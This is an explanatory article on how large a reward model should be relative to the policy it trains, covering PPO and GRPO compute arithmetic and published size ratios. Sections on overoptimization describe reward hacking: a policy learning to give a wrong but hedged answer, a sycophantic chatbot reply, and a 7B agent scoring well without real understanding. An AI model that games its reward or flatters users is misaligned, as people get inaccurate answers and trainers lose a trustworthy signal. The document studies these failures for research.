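# How large a reward model should be relative to the policy it trains

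## What the reward model and the policy each do in post-training

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns that text predictor into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score, and the training code changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

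The score can come from different places. If the prompt is a sum with a known result, a few lines of code can check the answer against a key. A request for advice or for a summary has no key, so developers bring in a second model to do the scoring. The model under training is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that picks actions. A *reward model* is any learned model whose scores or preferences train the policy. Usually both are language models, and both draw on the same hardware. (Some methods, notably direct preference optimization, train the policy straight on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem of splitting a budget between the two hardly arises there.)

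### One training step

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use a prompt that will serve as an example here: "Do you know who the South African president is?" A policy does not hold one answer to that prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, and sampling from it several times gives several different answers. Say the training code draws four. The reward model reads the prompt together with each answer and returns scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 (invented numbers). The average is 1, so the first answer did better than the policy's usual and the last did worse. The update then follows a rule that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, puts at the centre of the chapter on training algorithms:

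change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives the answer. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π, raises that probability. Ψ measures how good the answer was, commonly as its score minus a baseline. If the baseline is the average score, the first answer has a positive Ψ and becomes more likely, the last has a negative Ψ and becomes less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. The code then repeats the process with new prompts, often for thousands of batches.

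People take no part in this loop. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. In this stage, the policy learns about human preferences only through the reward model's scores, so errors in those scores affect what it learns.

### Where the scores come from

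Human judgements are collected at an earlier stage. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields from six pairs (for four answers) to 36 (for nine). They then took a language model already trained to imitate human-written answers, removed its last layer, which produces next-token predictions, and had it output a single number instead. A model that reads an answer and returns one number without writing any text is a *scalar reward model*.

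The usual way to fit one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the person actually made:

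loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example from Liu and colleagues, an older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that political positions change. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's. If a half-trained reward model scores GPT-4's answer 1.5 and the other 0.3, the probability it assigns to the person's choice is σ(1.2), or about 0.77, and the loss is about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, that probability would drop to 0.23, the loss would rise to about 1.46, and the correction to the scores would be more than three times as strong.

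The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. The label also doesn't record why one answer was preferred. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more hedged, so a reward model that scores length would fit this pair just as well as one that scores correctness. Learning to separate correctness from length takes many more comparisons and a network that can represent the distinction.

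A *judge* is a language model that does the same job but keeps its text output. It receives instructions on how to assess, the user's prompt and one or more answers, and it writes a verdict. Lambert reprints an early judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge writes a short explanation comparing two answers, then gives a letter for the winner or for a tie. The prompt also includes a warning against favouring an answer for its length or position. The training code can convert the letter into a reward. A judge that writes out reasoning before its verdict is a *thinking judge*, and one that gives the verdict immediately is an *answer-only judge*. Developers can prompt an existing model to act as a judge without any preference data, or they can train one for the purpose. A sampled verdict may differ from one run to the next, so people often set the sampling temperature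 (the amount of randomness) to zero.

### PPO, GRPO and the networks they keep in memory

The training algorithm determines how many networks are needed besides the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, involves four networks: the policy, the reward model, a reference model (a frozen copy of the policy from before training, used to measure how far the policy has moved) and a *value model*. The value model predicts, token by token, how much reward is still to come. This prediction is the baseline, so a token gets credit only for doing better than expected. PPO also clips its updates, so once a well-scored token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction since sampling, raising it further in that step does not improve the training objective.

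The value model is itself a large language model, and it trains alongside the policy. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the weights of their reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. In a setup like that, choosing the reward model's size also determines the value model's size.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced the method, gives two reasons. A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to make one accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the finished answer. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's runs), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The invented scores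 from before, 2, 1, 1 and 0, become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and every token in an answer gets that answer's figure. Training still uses the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Lambert notes that many developers who train on problems with checkable answers also switch off the penalty that needs the reference model.

### When the score and the quality come apart

That penalty rests on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's:

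KL = Σ π(answer) × log( π(answer) / π_start(answer) )

The sum runs over all possible answers. If a policy starts with even odds between two answers and ends up giving the first a 90 per cent probability, its KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero.

Developers commonly subtract a multiple β of this quantity from the reward, so that drifting costs the policy something. Liu and colleagues give the formula for where such training would end up if it ran all the way to its optimum:

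optimal π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)

The policy's probability of giving an answer depends exponentially on the answer's reward divided by β, so small errors in the reward can change the policy a lot. If β is 0.5 and the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one are e², or about 7.4, times what they should be. Raising β reduces the effect of the error, but it also reduces the effect of correct differences in reward.

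*Best-of-n* optimizes for the same scores without any training, by sampling n answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that PPO reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other.

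*Overoptimization* occurs when continued training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a KL divergence budget beyond which performance can plateau or degrade.

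Observing this requires a measure of true quality, and collecting enough human labels is expensive. Both teams instead used a *gold evaluator*, a stronger model or an answer key that stands in for true quality in an experiment and does not train the policy. Gao and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained smaller ones, of up to 3 billion, on its preferences. Aouad and colleagues used one of 70 billion and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion. This makes the measurements cheap and clean, but the measure of true quality is only another network's output, so any flaw it shares with the trained reward model goes undetected.

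*Exploitation*, also known as reward hacking, means that the policy earns reward through the reward model's errors. If the reward model was trained mostly on pairs in which the longer and more careful-sounding answer won, the policy might learn to answer the earlier question about South Africa's president with "As far as I know, Jacob Zuma is the president, but offices change hands, so please check a current source." This answer is wrong, but it has the length and careful tone that the reward model learned to score highly. That example is made up, but Lambert reprints a similar chatbot reply, which responds to a user's claim to "identity as God" by calling it "incredibly powerful". Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce such replies when it gives too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy. In experiments, Gao and colleagues treat the gap between the trained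 reward model's score and the gold evaluator's score as a sign of how much exploitation is occurring.

### Size, compute and skill

People who call a reward model "bigger" or "stronger" often conflate its parameter count, the compute it uses for each judgement, and its skill at the task. These can vary independently, and much of the confusion about how large a reward model should be comes from treating them as one.

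Parameter count, the number of weights in the network, largely determines how much memory a model takes up. Compute per judgement depends on both the parameter count and the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A scalar reward model reads the answer only once, while a thinking judge runs the network again for every token of its reasoning, so a small judge that writes several pages can use more compute on one answer than a larger scalar model does.

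Skill, for a reward model, is how reliably it ranks answers the way the true criterion would. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6 per cent of the time. That sounds poor until one learns that the labelers agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time. (It is not quite a ceiling, since a model that always predicted the majority's choice could do better than any two people agree.)

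More parameters tend to make a model more capable, but so do better data and fine-tuning. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For reward models, Gao and colleagues guessed that two models with the same validation loss (their error on comparisons held back from training) would be equally robust to optimization, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. Their results gave what they call weak evidence for this. If the guess is right, parameters matter because they improve accuracy, and a developer who can get the same accuracy at lower cost by collecting more comparisons should probably do that.

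The *capability gap* is the difference in task skill between the reward model and the policy, and it need not match their difference in size. It is hard to measure because a scalar reward model writes no answers to compare with the policy's. The two models often share a *lineage*, meaning the base model and fine-tuning history they come from. Lambert says the reward model usually starts from the same instruction-tuned model as the policy, and DeepSeek trained its reward model from the base version of the model that became its policy. A shared lineage might make the policy's answers easier to score, or it might leave both models with the same blind spots.

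The reward model and the policy draw on the same budget of chips and money. A larger reward model, or one that reasons for longer, leaves less for a larger policy, more sampled answers or more training steps. A smaller one, or one that reasons more briefly, may waste the policy's training because the policy learns to exploit its errors. The question is therefore how to divide a fixed budget between the two models.

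## What a reward model costs next to the policy

A reward model can take up very different shares of a training run's arithmetic, time and memory. Arithmetic is the easiest of the three to estimate before the run.

### Counting operations

A language model's weights are mostly in large matrices. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token, whether the model is reading or writing the token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the error would change with each weight and with each layer's inputs. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open code-generation model, estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a training update takes about 6N operations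 per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two figures and leaves out most of the compute for attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text, but it is small when the number of tokens is far below 12 times the model's width. For a model 4,096 units wide, which is common at around 8 billion parameters, attention would take as much compute as the weights at about 49,000 tokens. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one more forward pass, which raises an update to 8N.

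In one PPO step, every token of an answer goes through the networks several times. Let N be the size of the policy (and of its frozen reference copy), R the size of a scalar reward model and V the size of the value model:

| Step | Operations per answer token |
|---|---|
| Policy writes the answer | 2N |
| Reference model reads it | 2N |
| Reward model reads it | 2R |
| Value model reads it | 2V |
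| Policy update | 6N |
| Value model update | 6V |
| **Total** | **10N + 2R + 8V** |

GRPO has no value model, so its total is 10N + 2R, or 8N + 2R if the developer also drops the reference model. These sums leave out the compute each network needs to process the prompt, and they assume that each answer is used for only one update. By these sums, a parameter added to a scalar reward model adds a quarter as much compute as one added to the value model and a fifth as much as one added to the policy.

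### Three worked cases

The figures in these cases are arithmetic from the formulas above, not measurements.

**(a) A 175B policy with a 6B reward model and a 6B value model.** Ouyang and colleagues used these sizes for their largest InstructGPT model. Each answer token takes 1,750 + 12 + 48 = 1,810 billion operations. The reward model accounts for 12 billion of these (0.7 per cent) and the value model for 48 billion (2.7 per cent).

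**(b) With the same policy and both the reward and value models at 175B**, the total becomes 1,750 + 350 + 1,400 = 3,500 billion, or 1.93 times as much. The value model accounts for four fifths of the increase. If the reward model grew to 175B and the value model stayed at 6B, the total would rise by only 19 per cent. But a value model initialized from the reward model grows with it, and Ouyang and colleagues gave the extra compute as one reason to stay at 6B.

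In their actual run, they also mixed in eight pretraining examples for every answer to stop the policy from getting worse at standard language tasks. If each example was as long as an answer, this adds 48N per answer token, so moving from (a) to (b) raises the total by about 17 per cent instead of doubling it.

Training the reward model takes additional computation, but only once. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 training prompts, covering perhaps 216,000 answers at an average of 6.5 per prompt, and made one pass through them. The policy wrote 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning. If the answers in both sets were equally long, training the 6B reward model took less than 2 per cent of the operations in case (a), and training a 175B reward model would have taken about a quarter of the operations in case (b).

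**(c) An 8B policy with an 8B thinking judge.** The policy writes a 1,000-token answer, and the judge reads it and writes 3,000 tokens about it. Under GRPO, writing the answer takes 16 trillion operations, the reference pass 16 trillion and the update 48 trillion. Processing the judge's 4,000 tokens takes 64 trillion, which is 44 per cent of the total, or half without the reference model. A judge of the same size that read the answer without writing about it would take about 17 per cent. The developer could run a 32B scalar reward model on the answer with the same 64 trillion operations.

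### Why operation counts mislead about time

A network can read all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, but it has to write them one at a time because each token depends on those before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt et al., 2026) describes this with two terms from parallel computing. *Work* is the total number of operations, and *depth* is the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Reading 1,000 tokens takes about the same work as writing them, but writing requires 1,000 passes in sequence and reading requires one. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each writing pass, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused unless it is writing many answers at once.

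Generating answers accounts for a quarter of the operations in a GRPO step without a reference model (2N out of 8N), but a far larger share of the measured time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of a run and found that generation took 49 per cent of the average step, and 58 per cent when the answers contained long reasoning. Earlier measurements that they cite range from about 70 per cent to over 90. Part of the reason is that answers vary in length. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, chips that finish early sit idle until the longest answers are done.

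A scalar reward model adds little to this wait because it scores each answer in one pass. A larger one still needs only one pass, so the extra time is modest if there are enough chips to hold it. A thinking judge can add much more. In case (c), it writes 3,000 tokens after the policy has written 1,000, so judging takes up three quarters of the sequential steps but only about half of the operations. More chips let the judge evaluate more answers in parallel, but they do less to shorten the wait for any single verdict.

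Memory is the third constraint. A frozen model stored at 16-bit precision takes two bytes per parameter. A model in training also needs its gradients, a higher-precision copy of the weights and two running averages for the optimizer, commonly 16 bytes per parameter in total. On those assumptions, case (a) needs about 3.3 terabytes before counting any intermediate results, and case (b) needs 6.3 terabytes. That is 41 chips with 80 gigabytes each against 79. The 175B reward model contributes only 350 gigabytes of this, because it is frozen, while the 175B value model contributes 2.8 terabytes. Besta and colleagues also note that the reward model is easy to offload, since it needs no backward pass. (In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, operations depend on the weights in use but memory depends on all of them.)

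### Dividing a fixed training budget

The cases so far let the total grow with the reward model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held it approximately fixed. They split the operations of a GRPO run into search (the policy writes answers), learning (the training code updates the policy) and reward (a reward model scores the answers). Their main variable, ρ, is learning's share of the total:

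ρ = learning / (search + learning + reward)

One study trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems at three compute budgets, sampling two answers per prompt. The policies used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so it gets fewer training steps within the same budget. At the largest budget and smallest adapter size, the 1.5B policy trained for 140 steps, and the study's scaling rule gives the 7B policy 30.

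They then fixed the policy at 3B and varied the reward. Three of the five rewards were rules. The first checked only the final answer, the second also checked formatting, and the third gave partial credit. The fourth reward was a low-compute proxy for a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, and the fifth was a real process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The runs with the highest reward had a ρ of about 0.72 under the rules, 0.45 under the proxy and 0.44 under the real process reward model.

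This could look like evidence that a policy needs less training when its feedback is richer. Wilhelm and Kao warn against reading it that way, and their own formulas show why. They assume that updating through adapters costs about 85 per cent of a full update, or 5.1N if a full update is 6N. With a rule as the reward, ρ is 5.1 / (5.1 + 2), or 0.72. Adding a 7B model that reads every answer from a 3B policy brings ρ down to 0.43, with no change at all in how the policy trains. Almost the whole difference comes from adding the reward model's cost to the denominator. On the same figures, the reward model takes about 40 per cent of the budget and the policy's own writing takes 17 per cent. (The proxy's 0.45 is harder to explain, because the paper calls the proxy inexpensive.)

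The experiment also provides little evidence about the best balance between search and learning. If each answer feeds one update, an extra training step adds search and learning in the same proportion. Adapter size hardly matters, since ρ is 0.719 with adapters equal to 1 per cent of the policy's weights and 0.721 with adapters equal to 8 per cent. The best runs under the three rules had ρ values of 0.719, 0.720 and 0.719, but nearly all the runs may have been close to 0.72 anyway.

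The process reward model's 40 per cent share produced no clear gain in benchmark accuracy. Wilhelm and Kao tested the trained policies on 250 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. The best policy trained with the process reward model averaged 71.4 per cent, against 70.8 for the best one trained on the final-answer rule, a difference of three problems in 500 and well within chance. A separate process-quality judge scored the partial-credit rule at 0.780 and the real process reward model at 0.761. It also gave higher scores to runs with a middling update share, while benchmark accuracy was usually highest in runs with a high one. The choice of evaluation changed which allocation looked best, though with differences this small some of the disagreement could be noise.

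Wilhelm and Kao turn their method into RACE, a protocol for finding a reasonable allocation from small pilot runs. For each combination of policy size, reward and budget, a developer runs a small grid and fits a curve of reward against the logarithm of ρ. The next runs go near the curve's peak if it lies inside the grid, or beyond the edge if it lies at one. If the fit is unstable, they stay close to the best pilot run. In checks on the existing grid, RACE always picked the right broad regime (high or lower update share), but this is a fairly easy test because ρ follows closely from the reward model's cost. New runs with larger adapters did not beat the best reward in the original grid. A flat line, which would mean that ρ has no effect, predicted left-out runs better on average than any of the curves.

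Wilhelm and Kao present RACE as a diagnostic that does not guarantee improvement. They list the study's limits: one model family, one algorithm, adapters only, few random seeds, mathematics only, and operation counts that do not model all hardware effects. Their recommendation to report the compute used for search, learning and reward separately still holds despite these limits, because a total alone would not show that 40 per cent of a compute budget had gone to scoring.

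### Ways to reduce the cost

GRPO drops the value model, which in case (b) would save 1,400 of the 3,500 billion operations per token and 2.8 terabytes of memory. The policy loses token-by-token credit, which Besta and colleagues describe as more faithful and less noisy under PPO. GRPO can also waste the compute the policy spends writing a group of answers. Gholipour and colleagues point out that if every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update. This is more likely with a judge that only marks answers right or wrong than with a scalar reward model, whose scores rarely tie exactly. A thinking judge also has to write a separate verdict for every answer in the group, which would mean 64 verdicts per prompt at *DeepSeekMath*'s group size.

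The reward model and the value model both process the same answer, so one network with a shared backbone and two outputs can do both jobs in a single pass. Besta and colleagues list this merger as one way to remove redundant work. But the value model has to keep training while the reward model should stay fixed, and if training changes the shared layers, the reward changes too.

A developer can keep one frozen base model in memory and attach a small adapter for each role. This saves a lot of memory, because only the adapters need gradients and optimizer data. It saves less arithmetic. Freezing the weights removes the part of the backward pass that computes their gradients, which would cut an update from 6N to about 4N, but Wilhelm and Kao estimate 5.1N after allowing for overheads. Sharing one base also forces the reward model to have the same size and lineage as the policy, so the developer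 gives up the choice of reward model size to save memory.

**Scoring answers as they arrive.** While the policy finishes the longest answers in a batch, a judge can score the shorter ones. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 4B thinking judge that runs on its own servers and receives each answer as soon as the policy has finished writing it. A rule checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, and the judge looks for faulty reasoning behind right answers. Ding and colleagues thought a 32B judge would be too slow to use during training, so they trained the 4B model on the 32B model's labels. The 4B model scored slightly higher than the 32B model on their error-detection benchmark (89.4 against 87.8). They also penalized overlong verdicts and picked an early checkpoint because it wrote shorter ones. With these measures, the judge added less than 20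 per cent to training time.

Their measurements allow a direct comparison with the operation counts. The operation shares below are arithmetic from the formulas above, assuming that every answer goes to the judge:

| Policy | Answer length (tokens) | Verdict length (tokens) | Judge's share of operations | Judge's share of time | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
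| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,100 | 3,000 | 35% | 18% | 16% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,300 | 3,200 | 7% | 14% | 23% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12,000 | 3,800 | 25% | 10% | 19% | 72% |

The operation counts overestimate the judge's time in some cases and underestimate it in others. With the 7B and 4B policies, the judge took about half the time its operation count suggests, or less. Overlapping probably explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the penalty for faulty reasoning applies only to right answers, so the judge could skip the wrong ones. With the 32B policy, the judge took twice the time its operation count suggests. Although it is much smaller than the policy, it wrote more tokens per answer and had to write them one by one.

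The judge's verdicts barely lengthened as the policy's answers grew from 1,100 tokens to 12,000, so judging took the smallest share of time for the policy that reasoned longest. Ding and colleagues say the verdicts stay short because finding an error in a solution does not need a very long response. Their judge's prompt also includes the correct answer, which probably helps. A judge of open-ended advice has no correct answer to compare against and may need to write more. The three runs used different numbers of machines (4, 8 and 16 nodes), so the trend is only suggestive.

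Some systems go further and let the policy write new answers while its weights are still updating. This saves more time, but the policy then trains on answers from an older version of itself. Gholipour and colleagues treat this as the central trade-off of asynchronous training. Ding and colleagues say it is uncertain how well their design would work in such a system.

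## The reward model sizes developers have chosen

In published recipes, the reward model has anywhere from about one-thirtieth as many parameters as the policy to more than thirty times as many. Closed labs rarely disclose these sizes, so the recent examples come mainly from companies that release their models' weights.

The oldest recipe in the table below, InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), is now of historical interest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) covers a small model for reasoning and tool use, and a companion overview, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), gives its size. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describe two generations of a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pair of models released on 24 April 2026, according to DeepSeek's model card (2026). One entry is a comparison run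 from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a research paper on training agents.

The ratio is the reward model's parameter count divided by the policy's. Most of the recent models are mixtures of experts, and for these the figures in brackets count only the weights in use for each token. (A name such as Qwen3-235B-A22B records both numbers: 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active.)

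| Policy | Policy size | Reward model | Ratio | Reward model's starting weights | Reason or role given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, largest | 175B | 6B scalar | 0.03 | A 6B GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks | Larger ones trained less stably and needed far more compute |
| InstructGPT, middle | 6B | The same 6B model | 1 | As above | One reward model makes policy sizes easier to compare |
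| InstructGPT, smallest | 1.3B | The same 6B model | 4.6 | As above | As above |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, human preferences | 30B (3B) | 235B (22B) thinking judge | 7.8 (7.3) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, trained further as a judge | Reasons about two answers, then scores and ranks them |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, long documents | 30B (3B) | 235B (22B) judge | 7.8 (7.3) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | Marks answers that draw on several documents |
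| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, agent research | 7B | 235B (22B) judge | 34 (3.1) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | Comparison run; the researchers found the judge unreliable |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T (32B) | Kimi K2 itself | 1 | The policy's own | Skill from checkable tasks carries over to judging the rest |
| Kimi K2.5, visual puzzles | 1.04T (32B) | Kimi K2 | 1 | The previous generation | Checks answers to synthetic puzzles |
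| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T (49B) | The policy itself | 1 | The policy's own | Reasoning skill feeds into the scoring; few human labels needed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B (13B) | The policy itself | 1 | The policy's own | As above |

Each row shows that a ratio worked well enough for someone to complete a training run, though even that is doubtful for the 7B agent. None of the rows shows that its ratio was the best available, because that would take several runs that differ only in the reward model, and developers rarely report such runs even if they do them.

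*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), another NVIDIA report, is a partial exception. It compares reward models trained from the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and finds that scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose with size. It also warns that the reward model with the top score does not necessarily produce the best policy, partly because RewardBench is an imperfect proxy and partly because reinforcement learning adds its own variance.

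### A small reward model under a large policy

Ouyang and colleagues trained a single 6B reward model and used it for all three of their policies, although they acknowledged that a 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss. They stayed at 6B because a 175B model needed more compute, and because its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model.

The reasons for choosing a smaller reward model would matter little if it produced worse policies. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that, in preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models". This is the paper's most relevant evidence for choosing a reward model's size, but it takes up only half a sentence and includes no win rates. If the finding holds, a reward model that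 predicted human choices better did not produce a better policy. Perhaps the gain in accuracy was too small to matter. Or perhaps the policies weren't optimized hard enough against the reward model to expose the difference, since each run used only about eight answers per prompt and applied a KL penalty throughout.

The evidence that the small reward model helped is firmer. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175B model trained only on human demonstrations about 73 per cent of the time. The team also used reward model scores to choose between checkpoints of their demonstration-trained models, because the scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The 6B reward model could therefore distinguish better answers from worse ones written by a model 29 times its size.

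The 6B reward model's small size is less surprising given its task, which was to generalize the labelers' judgement to new answers. It learned from their rankings of similar answers, most of which came from the demonstration-trained models that the policies started from. It did not have to write answers as good as the 175B model's, or work out for itself what makes an answer good. A small reward model would have a harder job if nobody had labelled comparable answers, or if the policy's answers had become too difficult for the labelers to assess.

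InstructGPT's reasons for using a small reward model apply only partly to GRPO. GRPO has no value model, which removes the concern about that model and most of the extra compute. A developer who uses GRPO and cites InstructGPT in favour of a small scalar reward model is therefore relying mainly on the paper's preliminary experiments.

The paper's main text describes a reward model that starts from the demonstration-trained model, but according to an appendix, the final one started from a 6B GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions. The team says this was "mostly for historical reasons" and that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the demonstration-trained model gave similar results. The 4.6 ratio for the smallest policy was a by-product of using the same reward model for every policy, which meant that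 differences between the trained policies reflected their own sizes.

More recently, Ding and colleagues used a 4B judge as the reward model for a 32B policy, choosing a small model for speed.

### Equal sizes

Developers often end up with a reward model the same size as the policy without choosing its size separately. According to Lambert, they usually start both from the same model, which makes the ratio 1:1.

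An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how little the size ratio determines about the resulting policy. The researchers trained 4B policies with 4B judges, using an off-the-shelf judge in some runs and one they had first trained for judging in others. They then rated the policies with a gold evaluator on an Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players from their results against each other.

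With answer-only judges, the policy reached a peak rating of 961 under the trained judge and 476 under the off-the-shelf one. On the standard Elo scale, a policy rated 485 points higher should win about 94 per cent of comparisons. Every run used the same policy size and the same judge size, so their rows would be identical in a table like the one above.

The result with thinking judges depended on when policy training stopped. The policy under the trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy under the off-the-shelf thinking judge was at 542. Training the judge therefore looked clearly worthwhile near the peak but slightly harmful at step 460.

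This makes it hard to draw conclusions from the published ratios. If two runs with the same sizes can differ by nearly 500 points because of how the researchers prepared the judge, then we can learn almost nothing about the effect of reward model size by comparing two companies' models. Those companies also differ in data, prompts, training length and almost everything else.

### A judge larger than the policy

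Among the developers in the table, NVIDIA goes furthest in this direction with its recent recipes. Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. To train it on human preferences, NVIDIA used a judge that it had further trained from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same judge and describes how it works. The judge reads the conversation so far, the user's latest request and two candidate answers. It reasons about each answer's strengths and weaknesses, scores both for helpfulness, and then ranks them.

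In that later recipe, the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so doubling the number of answers from 8 to 16 raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 120. The judge has about seven times as many active weights as Nemotron 3 Nano and writes out its reasoning for each comparison. This seems excessive if we consider only the number of operations.

Developers can limit the compute a large judge needs by using it for only some tasks. Besides the preference stage, *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a larger training programme of tasks whose answers can mostly be checked automatically. It lists about 350,000 tasks in total, covering mathematics, programming, science, tool use and other areas. The developers mention a language model as judge for only two groups, multi-turn instructions and long documents, which together have about 15,000 tasks. (Their share of actual training may differ,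 because each batch mixes the areas in fixed proportions.) For most of the rest, a test suite, an answer key or the final state of a database decides the reward. A judge nearly eight times the policy's size can therefore use a modest part of the total compute if it scores only the tasks that no less compute-intensive method can score.

The other likely attraction is that the judge already existed. Someone else had paid for its pretraining, so NVIDIA had to pay only to train it further and run it. In that position, it makes sense to choose the open model that judges best at a tolerable running cost. The judge's size relative to the policy follows from that choice, and would change if a better 70B judge came out.

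NVIDIA used another company's model as the judge, but this did not fully separate the judge's lineage from the policy's, so the two may share some blind spots. Before reinforcement learning, NVIDIA fine-tuned the policy on example answers, and some of those for general chat came from the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B. The policy therefore learned to imitate a version of the model that later scored it. If the judge favours text that resembles its own, this fine-tuning made that preference easier for the policy to exploit. NVIDIA's developers do not claim that this happened, but the different base models do not rule it out.

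*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also needed hand-written rules, even with a large judge. It adjusted the judge's rewards for answer length and added a bonus for concise answers that met a quality condition. The paper credits these rules with containing the rapid growth in the number of tokens the policy wrote.

A reward model can be much larger than the policy it trains and still be exploited. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* describes teaching a model to predict what will happen in an environment after each action. In one comparison run on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the researchers had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct judge the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge had 34 times as many parameters, but it still gave high scores to predictions that showed no understanding of how the environment worked. The paper includes an example of such a response.

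Even a large judge with broad general knowledge can overrate a fluent prediction if it hasn't learned what happens when an agent opens a particular drawer in ALFWorld. The researchers' main method rewarded next-state prediction without such a judge, and it raised the same 7B model's ALFWorld score from 13.0 to 32.6. A control run that rewarded only well-formed output reached 15.1, so nearly all of the gain came from the prediction reward. These results don't show that large judges fail in general, because the researchers appear to have prompted their judge without training it further, whereas NVIDIA trained its judge for the job. The tasks were also quite different.

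### The policy as its own judge

Moonshot and DeepSeek have both moved towards using a single model for both roles. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, tasks with checkable answers get their reward from tests, rules or specialized checks. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, Kimi K2 judges its own answers. (Moonshot calls the judge a "critic", a word that in reinforcement learning usually means the value model. Here it means a judge.)

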